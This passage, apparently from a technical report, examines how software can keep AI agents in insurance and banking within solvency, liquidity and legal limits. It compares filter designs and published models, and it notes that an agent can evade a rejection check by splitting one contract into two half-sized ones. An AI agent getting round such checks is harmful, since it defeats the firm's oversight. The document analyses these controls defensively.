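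The firm's agents therefore share its headroom, which is the further risk the firm can take before it reaches a limit. In this example the headroom is 4.7 of additional non-life risk, and one treaty uses 4 of it. Every later check has to count that treaty from the moment it is approved, even if the accounts will not show it until next week. The later section on enforcement explains how software can reserve headroom in a ledger.

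Open quotes are harder to count because the firm doesn't know which ones brokers will accept. Suppose five quotes are outstanding, each adding 1 to non-life risk and each with a 30% chance of acceptance. If brokers accept all five, the ratio falls to 129.7%. Counting every quote in full avoids this, but the firm must then hold back the fifth quote. Counting only the expected increase of 1.5 would let it issue many more. If the brokers decide independently, the chance that they accept all five is 0.24%. The firm most needs that assumption to hold when the agent has priced all five treaties too low, but in that case brokers will probably accept them all.

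### When one calculation takes days

A computer can evaluate the standard formula almost instantly once the modules are known. Internal models are slower, especially in life insurance. A life insurer's liabilities often include guarantees and options whose value depends on decades of interest rates and share prices, and usually no formula gives that value directly.

Fernandez-Arjona (2020), in *A neural network model for solvency calculations in life insurance*, describes the straightforward method, nested Monte Carlo simulation. The insurer first simulates many versions of the coming year, the outer scenarios. To value its assets and liabilities at the end of the year in each one, it simulates many possible later developments, the inner scenarios, and averages the discounted cash flows. With M outer scenarios and N inner scenarios for each, the model runs M × N times. The SCR is the 99.5th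 percentile of the losses across the outer scenarios.

With 5,000 outer scenarios and 100 inner ones for each, the model runs 500,000 times. At one second per run, that takes a single processor almost six days. These figures are invented but reasonable. Krah, Nikolić and Korn (2019), in *Machine Learning in Least-Squares Monte Carlo Proxy Modeling of Life Insurance Companies*, put the requirement at several hundred thousand simulations and wrote that insurers were far from having the computing capacity. Faster computers have helped since, but an agent needs to answer a waiting broker in seconds or minutes.

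Insurers use proxy models, which are fast formulas fitted to the results of a limited number of runs of the full model. They still need the full model to produce those results.

Least-squares Monte Carlo (LSMC) is one of the two most popular methods. The insurer picks many outer scenarios but runs only a few inner simulations for each, so the individual values are very noisy. A regression then fits a polynomial in risk factors such as interest rates, share prices and mortality to these values, which averages out much of the noise. Krah and colleagues worked with 15 risk factors and noted that complex business, such as German life insurance, needs polynomials of at least the fourth degree. A complete fourth-degree polynomial in 15 variables has 3,876 terms, so their algorithm starts with a constant and adds the most useful term at each step until no further term improves the fit enough. The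 insurer then tests the polynomial on separate scenarios, for which it has run many inner simulations to get reliable values.

A replicating portfolio, the other popular method, imitates the liabilities with financial instruments. The insurer uses optimisation to choose amounts of bonds, swaps and share options whose cash flows match those of the insurance portfolio as closely as possible. It can value these instruments quickly, so it revalues them instead of its liabilities in every outer scenario. Choosing the instruments is the difficult part. Fernandez-Arjona instead proposes a neural network that learns suitable building blocks from the data, and reports better accuracy than replicating portfolios on a variable annuity, a savings product with a guarantee.

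Neither proxy takes a new treaty as an input. An LSMC polynomial describes how one fixed portfolio reacts to interest rates, mortality and other risks, and adding a contract changes the portfolio. For many contracts, the firm can store its existing portfolio's loss in each of the 5,000 outer scenarios, calculate the new treaty's loss in the same scenarios and add the two. Roughly the 25th largest total marks the 99.5% point. Adding and sorting the losses takes less than a second once the treaty's losses are available. This method doesn't work when a decision changes the value of existing contracts. For example, if an agent buys shares for a fund that pays bonuses to policyholders, the purchase changes the value of every guarantee attached to that fund, so the stored losses are out of date.

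*How wrong is a proxy?* depends on the portfolio and on the part of the distribution that matters. *Solvency assessment within the ORSA framework* (2012) compared LSMC with full nested simulation for an insurer's own risk and solvency assessment, which looks several years ahead. The figures are relative differences in the solvency ratio:

| Point in the distribution | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
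|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.76% | 8.66% | 4.80% |
| 50% | 0.03% | 3.15% | 2.60% |
| 75% | −1.42% | −1.95% | −4.75% |

The paper calls these differences very low. The one-year differences are low for a long-term plan, but they are too large for an agent working close to a limit. At a ratio of 130.7%, a relative error of 1.42% is 1.9 percentage points, which is more than the 0.7 points by which the first treaty in the example cleared its floor. The three-year error of 8.66% would be more than 11 points.

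These errors are also for fairly ordinary outcomes, whereas the SCR depends on the worst 0.5%. The proxy contained only two market risk factors, far fewer than the 15 in the later work by Krah and colleagues. Their proxies appear particularly weak in the tail, because several of the worst scenarios in their test data lay outside the range of stresses to which they had fitted the polynomial, and a fourth-degree polynomial can be badly wrong outside its range. Their tests included 129 scenarios around the SCR, which are the right ones to test, but calculating reliable values for them takes so much computing power that Krah and colleagues do not consider it feasible as a routine test.

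Some of the error cancels when a firm uses the same proxy before and after an action. If the proxy puts the SCR 1% too low both times, the estimate of the treaty's marginal SCR is also only about 1% too low, or 0.03 in the example. A mediocre proxy is therefore good enough for checking whether an action improves the firm's position, but not for checking a floor of 130%, which depends on the level of the SCR and is affected by the full 1% error.

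### What the safety margin has to cover

A check that uses estimates should stop before the estimated ratio reaches the floor. Three kinds of uncertainty call for a margin: the proxy may be wrong, the data may be old, and other decisions may be under way. One way to include all of them is this test:

(OF − d) / [(1 + e) × SCR*] ≥ 130%

OF is own funds at the last valuation, and d is an allowance for how far they may have fallen since. SCR* is the estimated SCR, including the proposed action and every decision approved but not yet booked, and e is an allowance for proxy error. The table shows how quickly modest allowances use up the example firm's headroom.

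| What the test allows for | Highest estimated SCR that passes | Headroom in non-life risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 115.4 | 4.7 |
| A proxy error of 1% | 114.2 | 3.4 |
| The same, and own funds 1 lower than recorded | 113.5 | 2.5 |
| The same, and an approved contract that adds 2 | 113.5 | 0.5 |

The first two allowances take up almost half the firm's headroom, so it has to refuse the first treaty, which adds 4. If the estimates were exactly right, the firm has turned down a profitable contract without protecting anyone. But it gives up nothing by counting the approved contract, because that contract uses real capacity.

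An allowance of 1 for old data is small. Suppose the firm has assets of 1,000 and liabilities of 850, which leaves own funds of 150. If the assets lose 0.5% and the liabilities stay the same, own funds fall to 145 and the ratio drops from 134.7% to 130.2%. One mediocre day on the markets would therefore use up nearly all the headroom. The allowance should grow with the age of the data. If daily market movements are independent, the typical size of the total movement grows with the square root of time, so four-day-old figures need about twice the allowance of one-day-old figures. This rule is too optimistic in a crisis, so a firm would do better to stop relying on old figures once markets have moved by more than a set amount.

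The firm can estimate e by comparing the proxy with the full model on past dates and decisions, especially near the limit. It needs a bound that the proxy's optimistic errors rarely exceed, not the average error, in which positive and negative errors cancel. A market crash can cause both a sudden fall in own funds and a large proxy error, because it pushes the proxy beyond the stresses to which the insurer fitted it. The firm may therefore need both allowances at once. Adding them in full restricts the agent's decisions more, but it is the safer choice for a hard limit.

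It is cheaper to use the full model only for close cases. If we ignore the age of the data and assume that the true SCR always lies within 1% of the estimate, any estimate up to 114.2 certainly passes and any estimate above 116.6 certainly fails. The firm needs a slower calculation only for estimates between those figures, and the result is "cannot tell" until that calculation finishes. The first treaty, at 114.8, falls in this range, while the second takes the SCR to 118.3 and fails without further work. If the slower calculation finishes before the broker goes elsewhere, the firm keeps much of the business it would otherwise lose. The certainty of these results depends on the 1% figure, which is estimated from past tests and can't be proved by software.

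### A bank's cash as the limit

The calculation is simpler when a bank's limit is cash, because a $1 payment reduces the balance by exactly $1, with no correlations to account for. Large payments between banks go through systems such as CHAPS in Britain and Fedwire in the United States, which settle each payment immediately and in full. A bank pays with money at the central bank, and getting more of it during the day ties up collateral. Cash managers therefore try to fund outgoing payments with incoming ones, and hold back less urgent payments if money is short. They are uncertain about what will come in and what clients will want to send.

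In the Bank for International Settlements working paper *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) tested whether a general-purpose language model could make such decisions. They told OpenAI's o3 model to act as a bank's cash manager and described three situations to it. The model had no special training or information about a particular payment system. They ran each prompt ten times, each time in a new session.

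| Facts in the prompt | Usual answer | Runs with that answer |
|---|---|---|
| $10 available, two $1 payments waiting, possible urgent payment of $10 next period | Delay both payments | 10 of 10 |
| $10 available, $1 and $2 waiting, 90% chance of receiving $2 now, 50% chance of an urgent $10 next period | Send $1, hold $2 | 9 of 10 |
| $5 to pay in period one, 90% chance of an urgent $10 in period two, 99% chance of receiving $5 in each | Obtain $5 of liquidity at the start | 8 of 10 |

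In the first situation, the answer stayed the same when the researchers changed the word "urgent" or scaled the amounts up to billions. When they lowered the probability of the urgent payment to 0.5%, the model still delayed both small payments in all ten runs, and at 0.1% it did so in seven. Aldasoro and Desai read this as a clear precautionary motive. The model could also be insensitive to the odds, because holding up every payment for a one-in-200 event is expensive if delays cost anything.

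The second answer is worse than its consistency suggests, as the paper partly acknowledges. After sending $1, the bank has $9 and cannot make the urgent payment unless the expected $2 arrives. The chance of a shortfall is 10% × 50%, or 5%, if the two events are independent. Sending the $2 payment instead carries the same 5% risk and settles twice as much, while sending nothing carries no risk of a shortfall, so the usual answer is neither the most efficient nor the most cautious. If the bank had a hard rule to keep $10 free for urgent payments, nine of the ten runs would have broken it, all except the one that delayed both payments.

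In the third situation, the model's reasoning summary gives the probability of having to borrow later as 0.00045, but the figures in the prompt imply about 0.018, which is 40 times as high. With $5 at the start, the bank can make the urgent payment only if both incoming payments arrive, so the probability of a shortfall is 0.9 × (1 − 0.99²), assuming the two are independent and a missed payment does not turn up later. The model's recommendation still holds, because another $5 of liquidity would cost 7.5 cents and would pay for itself only if the borrowing rate were around 80% or higher. But if the bank had a limit on the probability of a shortfall, say 0.01, the same mistake would have made a decision that breaches the limit appear to meet it. This is a good reason to have ordinary software calculate the probability and supply it to the model.

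The researchers also had ChatGPT's agent mode, with GPT-5, fill in an online form containing more cash-management questions. Some questions described suspicious instructions, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who normally sends $1 million to $5 million. The agent completed the form on its own and tended to ask for human help with the suspicious cases. The paper gives no scores for this part.

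The experiment tested the consistency of the model's answers much more than their correctness. The liquidity limits were stated only in the prompt, and no software blocked payments that exceeded them. The working paper concludes that the agent "closely replicates" prudent practice. In the later version for the *Journal of Financial Market Infrastructures*, Aldasoro and Desai write more cautiously that its recommendations are "broadly consistent" with such practice, which fits the evidence better. o3 is now an old model, and newer ones may well avoid these arithmetic errors.

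A newer model would still face the problem of the two treaties. If two of a bank's agents each see the same $10 and send $6, the bank is $2 short. Banks also depend on each other, because one bank's outgoing payment is another's incoming one. If every bank's agent waits for money to arrive before paying, none arrives, and the 99% in the prompt is no longer true. Aldasoro and Desai's policy brief *From prompts to payments* recommends simulating many such agents together before payment systems adopt them widely, and keeping people in charge of the decisions until then.

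## Filtering out decisions that break a constraint

Once software can estimate how a decision affects capital, the firm has to choose how to handle decisions that would break a limit. It can remove them from the agent's options in advance, block them when the agent proposes them, change them into permissible ones, or allow them but penalize the agent. Only the first three can guarantee that no forbidden decision takes effect. Much of the research on AI agents in insurance and investment uses penalties, sometimes even for rules that allow no exceptions.

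### The feasible set

Let s be the state of the firm, including its own funds, its portfolio and the contracts it has approved but not yet booked. Let a be a proposed action. The feasible set in that state is

F(s) = { a : gᵢ(s, a) ≤ 0 for every constraint i }

where each gᵢ is a test that comes out positive if the action breaks constraint i. For a solvency floor of 130%, the test is g = 1.3 × SCR − OF, where both the SCR and own funds (OF) are the figures after the action. For a sanctions list, g is 1 if the counterparty is on the list and 0 if not.

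The insurer in the previous section had own funds of 150, an SCR of 111.4 and room for another 4.7 of non-life risk. A treaty that adds 4 is in its feasible set, but once the insurer accepts that treaty, a second identical one falls outside the set.

Software can filter decisions only by what it can verify. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compares filters for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. The paper separates the safe actions from the smaller set that a checking function has verified as safe. The function may reject a safe action but must never accept an unsafe one, so the verified set excludes any action whose safety the function cannot determine.

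An action can also be harmless today but leave the firm with no permissible option tomorrow. Suppose a bank has $10 in cash, an optional $6 payment it could send now, an unavoidable $10 payment due tomorrow, and no money coming in. A check that covers only the next step would allow the $6 payment, leaving the bank with $4 when the $10 is due. Krasowski and colleagues avoid such dead ends by verifying an action only if every state it could lead to offers at least one further verified action. A system that starts in a state with a verified action can then always find another. This guarantee depends on a model that covers everything the environment might do, and it generally fails if disturbances are unbounded.

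### Four filter designs

The second treaty shows how the designs differ. It would add 4 to non-life risk when the insurer has room for only 0.7.

| Design | What happens to the second treaty | Can it hold at every decision? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer only feasible actions | Full acceptance is not among the agent's options | Yes | Someone must list the options in advance |
| Reject infeasible proposals | The acceptance does not go out | Yes | Doing nothing may also break a rule |
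| Replace with the nearest feasible action | The agent accepts about 17% of the treaty | Yes | "Nearest" needs a measure |
| Penalise violations | The acceptance goes out if the profit exceeds the penalty | No | Nobody knows how large the penalty must be |

Action masking, which offers the model only feasible actions, suits decisions with few options. If a claims agent can pay, decline or refer a claim, software can test all three options and remove the ones that fail before the model chooses. A reinsurance treaty has a share, a limit, a price and a wording, so the software can't list every possible version. Krasowski and colleagues found masking easy to implement for separate options, but they know of no efficient general method for continuous quantities unless the feasible region is close to a box, meaning a fixed range for each quantity. An option that passed the test can also become infeasible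 if another agent uses the headroom while the model is generating its answer, so the software still has to test the final choice.

Rejection takes less computation, since the software tests only the one proposal. Its weakness is that refusing can itself break a constraint. Declining a treaty is nearly always permissible, but declining to pay a valid claim is a breach of contract. The agent may also try again after a refusal. If it learns why the check refused its proposal, it can propose a smaller share, as the firm wants, or try to evade the check by proposing two half-sized contracts.

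For replacement, robotics researchers often use a random safe action or a fixed failsafe. An insurer has no use for a random treaty, but referring the case to an underwriter is a sensible failsafe. The more ambitious version, action projection, picks the feasible action closest to the proposal:

a′ = the â in F(s) that minimises dist(a, â)

Investment portfolios suit this design because an action is a list of weights, and the distance between two lists is easy to define. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) tested a variant on portfolios of 11 assets with a cap of 25% on each. Over five runs, the variant's mean Sharpe ratio (excess return per unit of volatility) was 0.70, compared with 0.60 for RAYEN, an existing method that also enforces the cap. The way a filter corrects a portfolio can affect risk-adjusted returns even when the limit is the same.

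A penalty lowers the agent's score for each violation but leaves every action available. Its practical advantage is that it requires no model of the environment, because the agent learns from experience which actions are penalized. Krasowski and colleagues consider such methods promising where unsafe actions do no major damage.

They also compared the designs in simulation, mainly on the task of keeping a small drone stable, using five learning algorithms and ten random seeds. Every filtered agent stayed within its limits, while the unfiltered agents sometimes broke them even after their learning had levelled off. Replacement gave the best average performance, and small numerical errors in projection sometimes left the optimiser without a solution. I would not expect this ranking to carry over to insurance, where the actions are contracts. Penalising the agent whenever the filter intervened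 improved performance and reduced interventions. This result is more useful because it means a firm can use a penalty to get better proposals and a filter to stop the remaining bad ones.

### On average or at every step

A limit on a sequence of decisions can apply to the average or to each decision. The standard model for averages is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). In a Markov decision process, an agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Its policy gives the probability of each action. A CMDP adds a cost C for undesirable steps and a budget d. In the version that *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses, the policy must satisfy

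E[ Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ] ≤ d

E is the average over all possible outcomes, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later costs less weight. If C is 1 for every breach and γ is close to 1, the constraint caps the average number of breaches. *Internalizing Investment Mandates* (2026), a study of portfolio allocation, also describes the common methods as aiming to bound the expected cost.

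*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) uses a small example to show the weakness of limiting only average damage. An agent can go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the episode. If no episode may have more than five units of damage, the best policy is to go left five times and then right. If only the average may not exceed five, going left with probability 5/6 each time is also optimal. The average damage is then exactly five, but the chance of more than five in an episode is (5/6)⁶, or 33%. If each unit were a breach of a counterparty limit and each episode a year, a firm could satisfy the average limit and still have more than five breaches in about one year out of three.

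Discounting makes this worse. With a daily discount factor γ of 0.99, a breach 250 days from now counts for 8% as much as a breach today. Discounting is reasonable for profits, but no supervisor discounts next year's breaches this way.

Limiting the average cost can still give a strong guarantee if the budget is small enough. If the budget is zero and costs can't be negative, any breach with a positive probability pushes the average above the budget. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly sets the costs so that, without discounting, the constraint caps the expected number of unsafe steps at a small number δ. The probability of at least one unsafe step can't exceed the expected number, so it is also at most δ. A firm that accepts a 1% chance of any breach in a year could therefore cap the expected number of breaches that year at 0.01.

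This method is conservative and rejects some acceptable policies. Suppose a policy has a 0.5% chance of a bad year with ten breaches and otherwise has none. It meets the 1% target, but its expected number of breaches is 0.05, five times the cap.

Other formulations do not use an average. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes one in which the total cost must stay within its threshold with probability 1. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes another that applies a limit at every time step, even while the agent is learning. Sanctions rules and solvency floors need a limit at every step, because lawful payments do not make up for one to a sanctioned person. An average is fine for a service standard such as claim settlement time.

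### Prohibitions as prices in Kurz's model

The utility-maximising insurer in Kurz's model faces six constraints, which cover capital, risk exposure, law, environmental standards, social and governance standards, and operational feasibility. Kurz then folds all six into one expression, a Lagrangian:

ℒ = E[U(π(a))] − λ₁(E[L(a)] − C) − λ₂(VaR_α(π(a)) − R) − Σ λᵢ Iᵢ(a)

Here π(a) is the profit from decision a, L(a) the resulting liabilities, C the available capital and R the limit on value-at-risk. The last sum has one term for each of the other four constraints. Iᵢ is 1 if the decision breaks constraint i and 0 otherwise, and the weight λᵢ is the penalty.

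Suppose utility is profit in euros, minus a €5 million penalty for breaking the law. A lawful decision earns €3 million and an unlawful one earns €9 million. The unlawful decision still scores higher after the penalty, by 4 to 3, so the insurer breaks the law. A €10 million penalty would reverse the result, but a more profitable offence could outweigh that too. The penalty prevents every breach only if it exceeds the most that any breach could gain, and a firm rarely knows that figure. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) likewise calls setting and adjusting λ, the weight on the penalty, the key challenge of Lagrangian methods, and adds that these methods do not ensure safety while the agent is learning.

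Kurz interprets each λ as a shadow price, meaning the gain in utility from relaxing a constraint slightly. This makes sense for capital, because a firm can ask what another million would earn, but not for a ban on paying a sanctioned person, which can't be relaxed slightly.

Later in the same paper, Kurz describes a compliance agent that works as a rejection filter instead. It passes an action only if the action is in the legal set, the environmental set, and the social and governance set. Otherwise it returns the empty set, and nothing happens. An orchestrator agent then approves or rejects the combined decisions. The filter would stop the €9 million decision that the Lagrangian selects. A system based on the paper would do better to use the filter for prohibitions and keep the Lagrangian for trade-offs.

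The filter still requires software that can compute whether an action is admissible. Kurz's sets include procedural fairness and stakeholder inclusion, which raise the same problem as fair value. The filter also has no "cannot tell" result.

The capital condition, E[L(a)] ≤ C, limits only expected liabilities, whereas the Solvency II test concerns a loss at the 99.5% level. Suppose an insurer's only contract has a 1% chance of costing €1 billion and otherwise costs nothing. The expected cost is €10 million, so capital of €50 million satisfies Kurz's condition, but the 99.5% loss is €1 billion, 20 times the capital. Kurz's separate limit on value-at-risk is closer to the regulation. So is a condition for the capital management agent, P(X > k) ≤ 1 − α, which allows total liabilities X to exceed the capital buffer k with a probability of at most 0.5% when α is 99.5%.

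The underwriting agent's own capital constraint adds up the value-at-risk of each accepted application. This sum can badly understate the risk. A house with a 0.3% chance of burning down in a year has a 99.5% value-at-risk of zero, because there is no loss in 99.7% of cases. The sum for ten thousand such houses is also zero, although about 30 of them burn down every year. The firm has to calculate value-at-risk for the whole portfolio, as the methods in the previous section do. Kurz ran no experiment that might have exposed these problems.

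### Dong's model of governed agents

Dong treats prohibitions as hard constraints from the start. The formal model behind the reinsurance agents is the Reinsurance Constrained Multi-Agent Simulation Process, or R-CMASP, which has nine parts:

⟨S, {Aᵢ}, T, {Ωᵢ}, O, C, R, N, U⟩

| Part | Meaning | Example for a windstorm treaty |
|---|---|---|
| S | Possible states of the whole system | Treaty, exposures, hazard, capital, portfolio, claims and regulatory status |
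| Aᵢ | Actions available to agent i | The pricing agent proposes a rate and terms |
| T | Probabilities of the next state, using external simulators | A capital model updates the SCR |
| Ωᵢ | Observations available to agent i | The treaty agent mainly sees the wording |
| O | Probabilities of those observations | An exposure report may be incomplete |
| C | Which agents may send messages to which others | The capital agent may write to the pricing agent |
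| R | Rewards for several objectives | Capital efficiency, portfolio risk, consistency and governance |
| N | Norms, meaning obligations, permissions and prohibitions | An internal limit on coastal exposure |
| U | External regulatory and solvency constraints | Solvency II |

The agents' separate actions together form a joint action **a**. N and U determine a set F of permissible pairs of state and joint action, and the agents' policies must satisfy

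Pr[ (sₜ, **a**ₜ) ∈ F for all t ] = 1

This allows no breaches, even if they are rare or the constraint holds on average. Dong acknowledges that real firms also have soft risk limits and temporary waivers, which the model leaves out.

The agents settle on a joint action by exchanging four types of message. A State message shares information, such as a structured version of the treaty wording. A Proposal contains a possible decision, a Critique challenges that decision, and a Constraint flags that the decision would break a rule. In each round, the agents read their messages, update their view of the case, run their tools and reply. They stop when no Critique is open and the proposal satisfies every active Constraint.

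For the property treaty in the previous section, the pricing agent first sent a Proposal for the rate. The capital agent replied with a Constraint because the solvency ratio would fall below its threshold under stress, and the portfolio agent sent a Critique about coastal concentration. The pricing agent revised the proposal, the other two accepted it, and a governance agent checked that all the agents' conclusions were consistent.

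Dong does not report what changed in the revision. A higher price alone rarely fixes a capital breach, so taking a smaller share is usually the only realistic remedy. The reinsurer in the first section needed a ratio of 145% and would have had 600/424, or about 141.5%, after a second windstorm treaty. To restore 145% through price alone, it would have to earn almost €15 million more on €20 million of cover.

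### What Lemma 1 needs

Dong's Lemma 1 shows how to turn any set of policies into one that meets the probability-one condition. It assumes that every infeasible joint action has at least one closest feasible joint action, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. The proof uses action projection, which moves the probability of each infeasible joint action to its closest feasible one at every step, so only permissible state-action pairs remain.

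The lemma also claims that every feasible action keeps its original probability, which cannot be true if the original policy ever proposes an infeasible one. Suppose an agent accepts €20 million of cover with probability 0.3, accepts €15 million with probability 0.5 and declines with probability 0.2. If €20 million is infeasible and the filter replaces it with €15 million, the closest feasible action, the probability of accepting €15 million rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The proof supports the weaker claim that the filter leaves feasible proposals unchanged, which is enough for a firm.

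That a feasible action exists is a bigger assumption. Suppose a hurricane costs the insurer 30 of its 150 in own funds, which lowers its ratio from 134.7% to about 108%. If F contains only actions that leave the ratio at 130% or more, it may be empty, because even doing nothing breaks the constraint. If F is empty, there is no closest feasible action and the lemma does not apply.

The feasible set therefore needs the before-and-after comparison from the first section:

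a is in F(s) if the ratio after a is at least 130%, or at least as high as it would be without a

Other rules, such as sanctions, still apply. Suppose the insurer now buys the reinsurance from the previous section, which lowers its SCR to 105.5 and its own funds by 2. The ratio rises to about 112%, so the purchase passes even though the insurer is still below its floor. Paying a claim in full from an adequate reserve reduces assets and liabilities equally, so own funds don't change and the payment normally passes too. A payment above the reserve lowers the ratio, but the insurer still owes it, so the rule needs an explicit exemption for such obligations.

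The probability-one condition then covers the agents' decisions, not the firm's solvency. Krasowski and colleagues call this compromise legal or passive safety in robotics. Unavoidable violations that others cause do not count against the agent.

"Closest" also needs a measure, and Dong does not define one. If the agent proposes to accept all of the second treaty and closeness means the share accepted, the closest feasible action is to take about 17% of it. If closeness means what the broker receives, the closest action is to accept everything and immediately reinsure most of it, provided the purchase brings the ratio back above the floor. If it means the number of changes to the contract, the closest action might be to exclude storm damage, which would make the contract worthless to the client. Each result is a different commercial decision that nobody has priced. Krasowski and colleagues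 warn that a distance may not exist when the actions are separate options.

Even with a good measure, the closest feasible action usually lies exactly on the limit. Taking 17% of the treaty brings the estimated ratio to 130.0%, so even a slight underestimate of the SCR would mean a breach. The safety margin should therefore be built into the limit before projection finds the closest action.

Another gap is that an individual agent may lack the information to make the replacement. In R-CMASP, each agent's policy depends on its own history of actions, observations and messages. But whether a joint action is feasible depends on the state of the whole firm and on what every agent does, as with the two simultaneous acceptances in the previous section. Only a component with access to both acceptances can make the replacement in the proof. This is a good reason to use a single gate outside the agents,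 which the next section describes.

### Memory without a language model

Dong's Proposition 1, the objection to deterministic workflows discussed in the first section, defines a workflow as a fixed function of the current state, sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ). The objection fails if the state can include the relevant history, as Dong's state S does through capital and the portfolio.

Castellano and colleagues prove a more precise result. When total damage must stay within a limit with probability 1, a policy that sees only the ordinary state can do worse than one that remembers the whole history. But it needs to remember only one number, the remaining budget K:

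Kₜ₊₁ = Kₜ − Dₜ₊₁

where D is 1 if the latest step did damage and 0 otherwise. With K in the state, a policy that looks only at the present can do as well as one with a full memory. The same idea works for amounts of money. If an agent may commit €50 million a month and has committed €38 million, a program needs only the remaining €12 million to refuse a contract for €15 million.

They also show how to calculate the smallest budget at which an action is safe, assuming the worst possible outcome at every later step. The calculation requires knowing which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. It could work for limits on the firm's own commitments, but not for catastrophe losses, because the worst possible storm would exhaust any realistic budget.

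Dong's Proposition 2 concerns whether the agents' discussion reaches an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, the outcome is feasible, no Critique is open, and no agent can improve the overall reward on its own without breaking a rule. The proof assumes that some feasible action exists, that the governance and compliance agents eventually force every infeasible proposal into a feasible one, and that the discussion ends. The outcome's feasibility therefore depends on the agents behaving as assumed. The proof also assumes that the agents propose any available improvement before stopping, but a language model may miss one.

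### What the experiment measured

Dong's experiment compared four configurations on 500 synthetic treaties, with three random seeds. The first three were a rule-based pipeline, a single language model with tools, and the full group of agents. The fourth was an ablation, which removed the agents for governance and human oversight from the full group to see what they contributed. All the configurations with language models used the same model and simulators.

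| Configuration | Pricing variance | Capital efficiency | Interpretation error | Rounds | Human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based pipeline | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.19 | – | 0.42 |
| Single language model | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 11.2 | 0.31 |
| Full group of agents | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 6.8 | 0.18 |
| Group without governance | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 7.1 | 0.27 |

Higher is better for capital efficiency, which is expected profit per unit of SCR, and lower is better for the other columns. The full group had 37% less pricing variance and 12% higher capital efficiency than the pipeline. The configurations ranked in the same order when Dong raised or lowered the solvency thresholds by 10%. Dong also checked that the synthetic portfolios resembled published market figures, though real treaty wordings are likely to be messier.

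Dong attributes part of the improvement to giving each agent a specialised role, but in the ablation without governance, the specialised agents misread treaties slightly more often than the single model (0.16 against 0.14). The improvement in reading treaties seems to come from having another agent check the work. The figures for rounds are not directly comparable, because 11.2 is the number of one model's internal reasoning steps and 6.8 is the number of exchanges among a group, each of which can involve several model calls.

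Human intervention fell to 18% of treaties, which is good only if the other 82% were sound, because a system that misses problems also calls people less often. The ablation figure of 27% is also hard to interpret, because that configuration lacked the agent that decides when people should step in.

Dong does not report how often final decisions broke a constraint in any configuration, which is the rate that matters for the formal guarantee. Besides the claim of fewer violating proposals, noted in the previous section, Dong reports only that the system without governance occasionally violated capital or portfolio limits. Language-model agents enforced the feasible set as part of their instructions, and no separate program carried out the replacement that Lemma 1 requires. Dong acknowledges that governance agents cannot guarantee that model errors are removed. The experiment therefore does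 not show that the probability-one condition held. Even zero violations in 1,500 independent cases would show only, with 95% confidence, that the violation rate was below about 0.2%.

### Agents that learn under constraints

Dong's agents followed fixed instructions. Other recent work trains agents by reinforcement learning, mostly with penalties or limits on averages.

*ClauseLens* (2025) models reinsurance quoting as a CMDP and gives extra weight to bad outcomes by using conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average result in the worst few per cent of cases. Each type of breach, such as insufficient capital, has a permitted frequency, called a supervisory tolerance. With a tolerance of 1%, an agent could break the capital rule in five of 500 quotes. Solvency II has no such allowance, because its 99.5% applies to the size of a loss, not to a share of decisions.

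In *Adaptive Insurance Reserving via CVaR-Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Macroeconomic Regimes* (Dong, 2025), an agent decides how much an insurer should set aside for claims. Dong tested it on workers' compensation and other liability business, and reports fewer solvency violations than with classical actuarial methods, at comparable capital efficiency. This is useful evidence about tail risk, but it shows only that violations were less frequent.

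A frequency is the right target when the outcome depends on losses that nobody controls. *A Hybrid Framework for Reinsurance Optimization* (2025) wants the probability of ruin over the planning period to stay below a target. It trains the agent with this reward, plus a small bonus for finishing solvent:

Rₜ = ΔSₜ − λ × 1{Sₜ < 0} − η × Premiumₜ

ΔSₜ is the change in the insurer's surplus, the second term penalizes a negative surplus, and the third charges for the reinsurance premium. The method then adjusts λ and η until the share of simulated paths that end in ruin is low enough. No filter could prevent every ruin, so limiting the probability of ruin is appropriate here. The result depends on the simulator, and a firm should repeat the test on new paths, because weights tuned on one set of paths may perform well on it partly by luck.

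Several investment papers from the second half of 2026 study a ban on short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price). Their algorithms learn by sampling portfolios at random around an average. In *Dynamic mean-variance portfolio selection with no-shorting constraints and unknown investment opportunity sets* (2026), the average always complies with the ban, but individual samples may break it. If the average holding in a share is 2% of the portfolio and the standard deviation is 5%, a normally distributed sample is negative about a third of the time.

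*Continuous-Time Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection Reinforcement Learning Problems for a Markov Regime-Switching System* (2026) proves, for its market model, that an algorithm can find the best portfolio under a ban on short selling without enforcing the ban on every sample. In *Optimal portfolio and consumption under no-shorting constraints*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) likewise use random portfolios for learning, then deploy only the most likely one, which complies. Samples that break the ban are harmless in a simulation, but if a firm lets the algorithm learn from live orders, each one is a real short sale unless a filter stops it before it reaches the market.

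## Enforcing the check outside the language model

A filter constrains an agent only if it checks every action that could bind the firm. In the reinsurance example, the agent can accept a treaty through an entry in the underwriting system, but an email to the broker may also bind the firm. The gate, the software outside the model that an action must pass through to take effect, therefore has to cover both, as well as any file that the payment system later processes.

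The simplest way to achieve this is to give only the gate the credentials for the payment, policy and order systems. The agent can only send proposals to the gate, and those systems accept requests only from the gate. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes such a gate, which lets a confused or manipulated model propose a payment but not make one. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) traces the idea to older principles of computer security, under which a system should check every access, keep the protective mechanism small enough to verify, and give each component no more rights than it needs. An agent that only prepares quotes needs no right to issue policies, and no agent should be able to edit the gate's rules.

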